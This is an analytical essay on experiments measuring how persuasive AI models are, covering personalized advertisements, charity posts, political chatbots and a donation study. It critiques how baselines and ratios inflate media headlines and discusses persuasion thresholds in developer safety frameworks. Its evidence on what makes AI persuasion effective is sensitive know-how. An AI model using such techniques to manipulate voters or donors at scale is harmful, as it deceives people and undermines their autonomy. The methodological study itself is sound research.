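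In the first study, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for "someone who is reserved and quiet". They rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale with one advertisement at each end. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert version (standardized slope 0.40, interval 0.16 to 0.63). Liking the matched advertisement and disliking the mismatched one produce the same mark on this scale, so no analysis can separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching.

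Participants in some of the later studies rated one message at a time, which is more realistic. The analysis still compared ratings of messages meant for the participant's type of person with ratings of messages meant for other types.

Matz and colleagues count 33 tests of matching, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. Only four of the 33 appear to involve a generic advertisement, and two of those were significant. The four come from the last study, in which ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each of 297 participants based on their most pronounced personality trait. Participants rated their own advertisement and a generic one for the same product. The table shows the personalized advertisement's lead, with an asterisk for differences significant at the 5% level.

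| Measure | Weekend in Rome | Nike sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated effectiveness (1–7), first advertisement seen | 0.43* | 0.17 |
| Willingness to pay, first advertisement seen | $117* | $5 |
| Rated effectiveness, both advertisements rated by each person | 0.24* | 0.11 |
| Willingness to pay, both advertisements rated by each person | $58* | $2 |

This is evidence for personalization, at least for the trip to Rome. A model can adapt an advertisement for a holiday more than one for a shoe, for example by offering nightlife to an extravert and art to someone curious. But the payments were hypothetical, and the advertisements may have differed in more than how well they matched the reader's personality. In the examples Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome text has about 70 words and the three personalized ones have about 95 to 120. If the other texts were like this, some of the $117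 may come from a longer and livelier description. An arm that saw texts personalized for a different personality would have helped to test this, because those texts would have been longer too.

### Ten cents for charity

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) included both generic and mis-targeted conditions and measured donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants each read six social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained one generic post, one addressed to the reader's own combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one addressed to a very different combination. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read a post written for young, non-religious,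 left-leaning women.

The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second, 164 laypeople wrote the personalized posts for their own demographic group, and the ten most effective posts earned $10 bonuses.

GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments (14.2% of the bonus per post compared with 12.7% in the first, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second). Using personal data had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones, but their share of the donated money was 3.8 percentage points larger than that of mis-targeted posts (interval 0.3 to 7.3).

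| Outcome | Generic | Personalized | Mis-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus per post, both kinds of author | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness (1–7), GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1–7), human writers | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Readers rated GPT-4.5's generic posts as highly as its personalized ones and its mis-targeted posts 0.38 points lower, so the gap between personalized and mis-targeted posts came entirely from the harm of a bad match. Mis-targeted posts raised as much in donations as generic ones, however, and personalization gained about 2.6 percentage points over both. It is hard to say why people would find mis-targeted posts less convincing than generic ones but give them the same amount of money. At about a cent per post, the donations may be too small to show the difference.

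Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization worked better in the second experiment because the human writers shared their readers' background. That can't explain the change in GPT-4.5's results, because its posts were the same in both experiments. Its personalized posts did not clearly outperform its generic ones in the first experiment (p = 0.77), but came close to doing so significantly in the second (p = 0.06). The change could be due to different participants, the different human posts shown alongside GPT-4.5's, or chance.

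All six posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so if personalization moves one cent from the generic post to the personalized one, the gap between them grows by two cents even though the total donated stays the same. Testing whether personalization increases giving would require showing some people only personalized posts and others only generic ones.

### Against the best single message

None of these AI experiments used a generic message that had outperformed others in a test. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) did, but it chose among a fixed set of messages instead of asking a model to write new ones. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers divided more than 5,000 people among four groups. The first was a control group, the second received messages chosen to suit their age, gender and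 party, the third received a random message from the same set, and the fourth received the message that had done best in earlier surveys.

The random message is an easy benchmark to beat, because a campaign that can run surveys has no reason to send one. Targeting also did better than the single best message, so its advantage here didn't come only from finding a good text. That advantage varied a great deal between the two policies in the study. Targeting on several attributes worked no better than targeting on one, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "we didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works".

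Tappin and colleagues chose each group's message using survey data on what had persuaded similar people, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to a reader from only a description of her. This difference makes it less surprising that GPT-4 did not benefit from being given ten attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which language models misrepresented the opinions of demographic groups, so many of GPT-4's inferences may have been stereotypes.

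How much a campaign can gain by targeting also depends on how much its messages differ in general quality. Stafford makes this point in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, discussing a study of political advertisements matched to personality. Matching had some effect, but the differences between advertisements were far larger. A campaign in that position should look for its best advertisement before it buys data for targeting.

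### Personal data in a conversation

The largest test of personalization in dialogue was in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI had personal data about the participant in some conversations but not in others. The researchers tried three methods of personalization.

1. **Data in the instructions.** The model received the participant's starting attitude and her written explanation of it.
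2. **Training on personalized conversations.** The researchers trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal data. These included the attitude and explanation, along with nine further items such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
3. **Personalized choice of replies.** A second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, with or without the same personal data.

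Across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any experiment added more than 1 point. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of the average conversation's 9.4-point effect. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence added five times as much as personalization did.

The 0.43 average covers methods that had unequal chances of success. Choosing among candidate replies added only 0.63 points to the commercial models, with or without personal data, so better data for that choice could hardly have added much. A well-designed system might gain more than 0.43 from the same information.

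The generic arm is also a flawed comparison because its conversations are already partly personal. If a participant writes that she opposes a housing policy because her rent keeps rising, the model has roughly the information that her attitude score and explanation would have provided, and it can answer her objection from its next reply onwards. The comparison therefore measures the value of having the data before the conversation starts, plus the value of anything in the data that the participant never mentions.

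The advantage of dialogue over a static message contains the rest:

M(personalized dialogue) − M(generic static message)
= [M(personalized dialogue) − M(generic dialogue)]
\+ [M(generic dialogue) − M(generic static message)]

The first step is about 0.43 points. The second was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5, and includes the effects of extra time, text and facts as well as the model's adaptation to what people wrote. Fitting the conversation to the person would therefore be worth between about 0.43 points, if adaptation accounted for none of the second step, and about 4 points, if it accounted for all of it. The experiment can't narrow this range.

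The debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is the main evidence that prior data can matter more. GPT-4's lead over human opponents was statistically significant when it had demographic data, but not when it lacked such data. Showing that the data made the difference requires comparing the two GPT-4 arms with each other, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two are close. Readers often treat the difference in significance as proof instead.

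The published figures allow a rough estimate of that comparison. With personal data, GPT-4's odds ratio against humans was 1.81, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 on the log scale. If the estimate for the generic arm was equally precise, its p-value of 0.31 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.21, so personal data multiplied the odds by 1.81 / 1.21, or about 1.5. If both arms were also compared with the same human benchmark, the interval for that figure runs from just above 1 to about 2.2. The data therefore probably helped, but the effect could be trivial or large. The debates were short, so GPT-4 may have had little time to learn about its opponent from her replies, which would have made prior data more useful than in the British conversations.

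### Too little data, or little to gain?

These results may mean that personalization adds little because a good argument persuades most people. Alternatively, the experiments may have understated its effect by giving the models poor data and comparing personalized output with a control that was already adapted to the reader.

Teeny and Matz took the second view in a published letter about the GPT-4 experiment. They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized its messages, and that ten simple demographic facts were no substitute for rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the personalization was slight. Participants who read correctly targeted messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than other readers to say the text would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. But they find the complaint about demographics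 puzzling, since party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns can also get such data but seldom have personality scores for voters. They add that they never claimed AI personalization can't work.

The evidence on the type of data leans slightly towards Hackenburg and Margetts. People's own explanations of their views are much richer than a list of demographic facts, yet personalizing with them added less than a point in the UK experiments. The personality studies do not establish the opposite view, because most had no generic arm and the one that did found a clear benefit for only one of two products.

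The mis-targeted arms also suggest that GPT-4 did personalize its messages. On NATO, messages written from the wrong attributes were more than 4 points less persuasive than those written from the right ones, so the attributes must have changed the text in ways that readers responded to. A plausible reason that tailoring didn't beat the generic message is that the generic message already used the argument with the broadest appeal, and tailoring replaced it with one that suited some people and irritated others.

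The stronger reason to wait before drawing a firm conclusion is that more capable models may make better use of a detailed profile. Matz and colleagues used a single trait because ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), when given a fuller personality profile, addressed the traits one after another instead of combining them into a picture of a person. The newest models in any of these experiments, such as GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, date from early 2025. None of the experiments tested a model that had been given a long record of what a person had read, bought or written.

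The cleanest test of personalization would combine detailed data about each reader with a static message, because a generic static message can't adapt to its reader. The American experiments on immigration and schools came close to this design. Their tailored message persuaded about as well as the generic one, but the experiments could easily have missed a gain as small as the one found in the UK.

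Errors in personal data can cancel the gain from personalization. If a correct profile adds *g* points to a generic message's effect and an incorrect one subtracts *h*, personalized messages do better on average only when the share of incorrect profiles is below *g* / (*g* + *h*). With the 0.43-point gain from the UK conversations and the 3.08-point gap between generic and mis-targeted messages in the GPT-4 experiment, the limit is 12%. This estimate combines results from two formats and treats every error as if the whole profile were wrong, whereas a purchased database is more likely to have one or two mistakes per person. A campaign could therefore tolerate errors in more than 12% of profiles, but it would need to know its error rate before choosing personalized messages over generic ones.

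## How the baseline turns one result into different headlines

The study that pitted AI against champion debaters ended with an experiment on charitable giving. In the first version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) called AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money. By the revised version's figures, it is more than three times as effective. Both multiples depend on a third group of participants, who talked with neither a canvasser nor a persuasive AI.

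### One difference, several ratios

Participants chatted for a median of ten minutes and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

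In the revised paper, the AI raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. A point is worth a penny per person, so the AI brought in 14.7p more per person than the canvassers.

Write *H* for the weaker persuader's effect against the control and *D* for the stronger persuader's lead. The stronger persuader's effect is then *H* + *D*, and

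ratio = (*H* + *D*) / *H* = 1 + *D* / *H*

*D* is the gap between average giving in the AI and canvasser arms, so it does not depend on the control group's average. *H* is measured from that average, so the ratio changes whenever the average does. Here the ratio is 1 + 14.7 / 6.6, or 3.2.

Nobody in the experiment went without a chat, so we don't know whether the control chat itself affected giving. People might give more after a pleasant conversation, or less if a pointless one irritated them. In the second and third rows of the table, we assume the control chat shifted giving by 3 points, in one direction and then the other, and compare both persuaders with no chat. The last two rows keep the actual control but use the ends of the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect.

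| Assumption | Canvassers' effect | AI's effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported, against the control chat | 6.6 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| Control chat raised giving by 3 | 9.6 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Control chat lowered giving by 3 | 3.6 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| Canvassers' effect at the low end | 1.5 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| Canvassers' effect at the high end | 11.6 | 26.3 | 14.7 | 2.3 |

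The range from 2.3 to 10.8 is rough because it holds *D* fixed, while an error in the canvassers' average would change *D* and *H* in opposite directions.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group, which had only 341 of the 2,888 participants. If the canvassers held about 1,020 conversations, as in the first version of the paper, the control group accounts for roughly three quarters of the sampling variance in *H*. A small control group was defensible because the preregistered comparison was between the AI and the canvassers and didn't use the control group, but it is a poor basis for a multiple. In the first version, the canvassers' effect was 6.4 points with an interval from 0.0 to 12.8. Because that interval reached zero, the "nearly 3x" multiple had no upper limit.

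A charity might also take "three times as effective" to mean that the AI raises three times as much money as the canvassers. That would be true only if people gave nothing after the control chat. The paper's main text doesn't give the control group's average donation. If that average was 30p, the AI arm would average about 51p and the canvassers' arm about 37p, so the AI would raise 1.4 times as much. If it was 10p, the AI would raise 1.9 times as much.

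The ratio of two effects can rise even while the gap between them shrinks. In the same study's experiments on policy attitudes, the AI's lead over the human persuaders fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 within months, but the ratio of their effects rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. The later ratio is almost meaningless, because the humans' remaining effect could easily be zero.

Percentage gains have the same weakness. The 41% and 52% gains for dialogue over static text are calculated as *D* / *H*, with the static message as the weaker persuader.

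A ratio is still useful to a fundraiser who wants to know how many canvasser conversations would raise as much extra money as one AI conversation. The answer is about three, assuming people would otherwise have behaved like the control group.

### Borrowing the other half of a comparison

The donation experiment measured all three groups together, but the most widely repeated claim about chatbots and political advertising combines results from separate studies. None of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues included an advertisement. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. It calls this "roughly four times larger" than the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies an advertising effect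 of about 1 point.

The comparison with advertising is useful because few readers know whether 3.9 points is a lot. One referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* praised it for adding context. But the two figures could differ for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as the sample, the year, the control group or how closely people paid attention.

The outcome measure can differ as well. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the paper, gives a realistic estimate for political advertising of less than one percentage point of vote choice. It describes the US chatbots' effect as 2 to 3 points on the 0–100 preference scale. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on that scale likes a candidate slightly more but still won't vote for them, so dividing one number by the other would compare different outcomes. Vargiu and Nai don't rely on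 these two numbers alone for their claim that the chatbots' effect is larger than the average advertisement's; they also cite a separate study of advertising.

The supplement by Lin and colleagues reports effects on vote choice, which are a better match for the one-point estimate. Because the election experiments compared each candidate's chatbot with the rival's, each candidate has two possible figures, both in percentage points.

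| Candidate | Difference from the rival chatbot's arm | Change from before to after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| Trump | 2.22 | 1.41 |
| Carney | 8.43 | 4.99 |
| Poilievre | 9.81 | 7.20 |

If an advertisement shifts vote choice by 1 point, each figure in the table is also the number of times larger the chatbot's effect is than the advertisement's. Chatbots are then 1.4 to 9.8 times as effective as advertisements, depending on the country, the candidate and the column. If advertisements shift vote choice by half a point, these multiples double.

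The second column is the closer match for an advertisement with no rival, even if it includes some drift, because the first column adds up the effects of two opposing chatbots. The Canadian rows also compare Canadian voters with an advertising estimate that may not hold in Canada.

Exposure time also differs. AEI puts the US conversations at about six minutes. If the average advertisement lasts 30 seconds and shifts preferences by about 1 point, its effect is 2 points per minute, compared with 0.65 for the chatbot's 3.9 points. Measured per minute, the same two results make the advertisement about three times as effective. This comparison isn't fair either, because twelve advertisements in a row probably wouldn't have twelve times the effect of one.

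One referee added that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign. Recent campaign figures also suggest that few of the voters contacted take part in a conversation. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic firm said it had sent over 3 million text messages and held over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one conversation for every 86 messages. The effect per conversation is therefore a poor guide to the effect per voter contacted.

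Head-to-head experiments avoid most of these problems. When Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and campaign videos on the same population, with the same questions and control group, the two were about equally persuasive. Newer models later raised support on immigration about 1.5 times as much as a video did. These experiments were about policies, so they don't refute a fourfold advantage for chatbots arguing about candidates, but they make that advantage harder to accept when it is calculated using a figure from a different study.

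Results on attitudes can't substitute for results on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI tried to change attitudes and to get people to sign petitions or donate. The AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A chatbot that changes opinions twice as much as an advertisement might therefore raise donations by only as much as the advertisement does, or by less.

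### From the paper to the headline

The wording of the advertising comparison varied as it spread. CBS News kept the qualifiers, reporting in October 2026 that short conversations "in controlled experiments" shifted voters' views more than political advertisements "typically do". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that these effects haven't appeared outside experiments, calls them several times larger than those of typical advertisements. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* drops the qualifiers and says the chatbots provide "better results than video or television ads", so a reader would reasonably assume that the study had tested such ads.

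The multiple grew in Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column. The Bulgarian article describes chatbots as 10 times as effective as television advertisements and other traditional media at changing opinions of a candidate. Cornell's press release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), also gives a figure of 10, but in percentage points. It opens with the finding that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more "in many cases".

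Either someone misread a 10-point shift as a tenfold effect, or someone divided the 10-point shifts from Canada and Poland by the 1-point effect of American advertisements. When the benchmark is about 1 point, both give the same number, so the mistake is easy to make and hard to spot.

Something similar seems to have happened in Corriere Toscano's *Elezioni decise dall'AI?*, an Italian news article which reports that Harris supporters changed their minds in Trump's favour 2.3 times more often than with traditional videos. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also gives the figure 2.3, but as the average number of points by which one party's voters moved. That shift may well be 2.3 times an advertisement's effect, but this wouldn't mean that 2.3 times as many people changed their minds, because an average can rise when many people move a little or a few people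 move a lot.

The outlets disagree about which voters moved further. According to Science News, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. AEI attributes the larger shift to Trump supporters, as does Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP.

Vanguard gave the results in points and avoided the borrowed comparison with advertising. It quoted David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, as saying that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote, and about one in 25 in the United States. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have switched anyway. Science News drew nearly the opposite lesson, reporting that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, though the one-in-25 figure can support either account.

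A second finding changed more in press coverage. In the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) gave the figure and mentioned the personal data, but didn't say that ties were excluded. *KIs sind deutlich überzeugender als Menschen* ("AIs are clearly more persuasive than humans"), in the Swiss computer magazine PCtipp, said GPT-4 was 64.4% more persuasive than humans. The article mentions the personal data, but the headline doesn't.

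"64.4% more persuasive" means that *D* / *H* is 0.644, which requires measuring the human debaters' effect against a control. Every participant in that experiment had an opponent, so *H* is unknown and no such percentage can be calculated from the data. The original result can be reported accurately in several ways. GPT-4 won 64.4% of the untied comparisons, which is 14.4 percentage points above an even split. It also won 1.8 times as often as it lost, so a headline could accurately report 81% more wins than losses.

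Coverage sometimes leaves out what a result was compared with, which can make a positive result look weak. The Bulgarian column also covers the UK experiments published in *Science*. It says that a static 200-word text written by an AI is not particularly persuasive and that the real effect comes from a ten-minute conversation. Yet the static messages raised agreement by 6 to 7 points compared with the control. They were less persuasive only in comparison with the conversations.

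The size of the effect in the same experiments also depends on whose opinions are averaged. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive configuration of a model shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Corriere Toscano reported only the 26-point figure, describing it as the amount by which the most persuasive model changed people's initial opinion.

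Tadepalli's summary of the study with debaters and canvassers holds up better. He said the AIs beat elite debaters and professional canvassers by about 5 points and also raised more money for charity. The 5-point figure is a direct difference between the AIs and those human groups, so doubts about the control chat don't affect it. It is also less striking than "nearly 3x", which may be why the researchers themselves put the multiple in the abstract.

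### What counts as dangerously persuasive

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe when a model's capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's framework covered persuasion until 2025. Any such threshold implies a comparison, because a model can change beliefs "substantially" only relative to what people would have believed without it, or after hearing from someone else.

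Developers have been explicit about the comparisons in their own tests. OpenAI ranked model replies against those of Reddit commenters, and Akbulut and colleagues, working for Google DeepMind, compared a model with one-sided information cards. Both tests used a benchmark instead of a control, so they could not measure a model's whole effect on people.

In the donation experiment, the choice of baseline could determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds a framework's limit. If the limit were a 15-point increase in donations, the model would exceed it compared with a neutral chat (21.3 points) but fall just short compared with professional canvassers (14.7 points). A limit of three times a professional's effect would be even more sensitive to the baseline. The model would exceed it at the reported ratio of 3.2, but not if the control chat had raised giving by 3 points and the researchers had measured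 both effects against no chat.

The right comparison depends on the threat. A government that already employs propagandists gains only what the model adds to their work, so the model should be compared with human persuaders. A fraudster without staff would otherwise have persuaded nobody, so the model's whole effect relative to a control group counts. The chatbots that campaigns now use can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so a model only as persuasive as a human canvasser could still do a great deal of harm, even though it would show no advantage in a head-to-head experiment.

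For this reason, a framework that relies only on human benchmarks would be too lenient. It makes more sense to set the main limit against a control and use the human comparison to judge how much a well-staffed attacker would gain. The measured outcome also has to match the threat. If effects on attitudes and behaviour are as unrelated as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found, a model that passes a test of changing opinions could fail one of getting people to send money.

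### Several arms in one experiment

Including both a control and a benchmark in the same experiment avoids most of the problems with borrowed benchmarks. The propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues had a no-article group and a group that read real propaganda, and the HPV trial had a no-message group and a group that read official leaflets. The most useful addition to the donation experiment would be a group that answered the donation question without chatting first. Its average would provide an estimate to replace the invented 3-point shifts. Another group that read the charity's own leaflet would show whether a ten-minute chat with either persuader had more effect than the leaflet.

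Additional arms require more participants, and how researchers divide the participants determines which comparisons are precise. When several treatments share one control and the comparisons with that control matter most, a common rule is to assign √*k* times as many people to the control as to each of the *k* treatments. With two persuaders and 2,888 people, that means about 1,196 in the control group and 846 with each persuader.

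Assuming again that the canvassers held about 1,020 conversations, this split would have narrowed the interval for their effect from 1.5–11.6 to roughly 3.0–10.2, and the rough range for the ratio from 2.3–10.8 to 2.4–5.9. It would also have widened the interval for the difference between AI and canvassers by about 20%. Researchers who intend to publish a ratio should accept that wider interval, but those who care only about the difference can keep the small control group.

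More arms also mean more possible headlines, because six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons and a press office can pick the most striking one after seeing the results. Naming the main comparison before collecting data limits this, as long as the abstract leads with that comparison. The donation experiment's main comparison was a difference in points, but the first abstract reported a ratio.

Naming the comparison arm, giving its raw mean, and giving differences before ratios would prevent most of the errors described here. For the donation experiment, the result would read: "After a neutral chat with an AI, people gave an average of *c* pence of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised this by 6.6p and a persuasive AI by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p." Anyone who wants the ratio of the two effects can calculate it from these figures, and should print the interval for the canvassers' 6.6p next to it.
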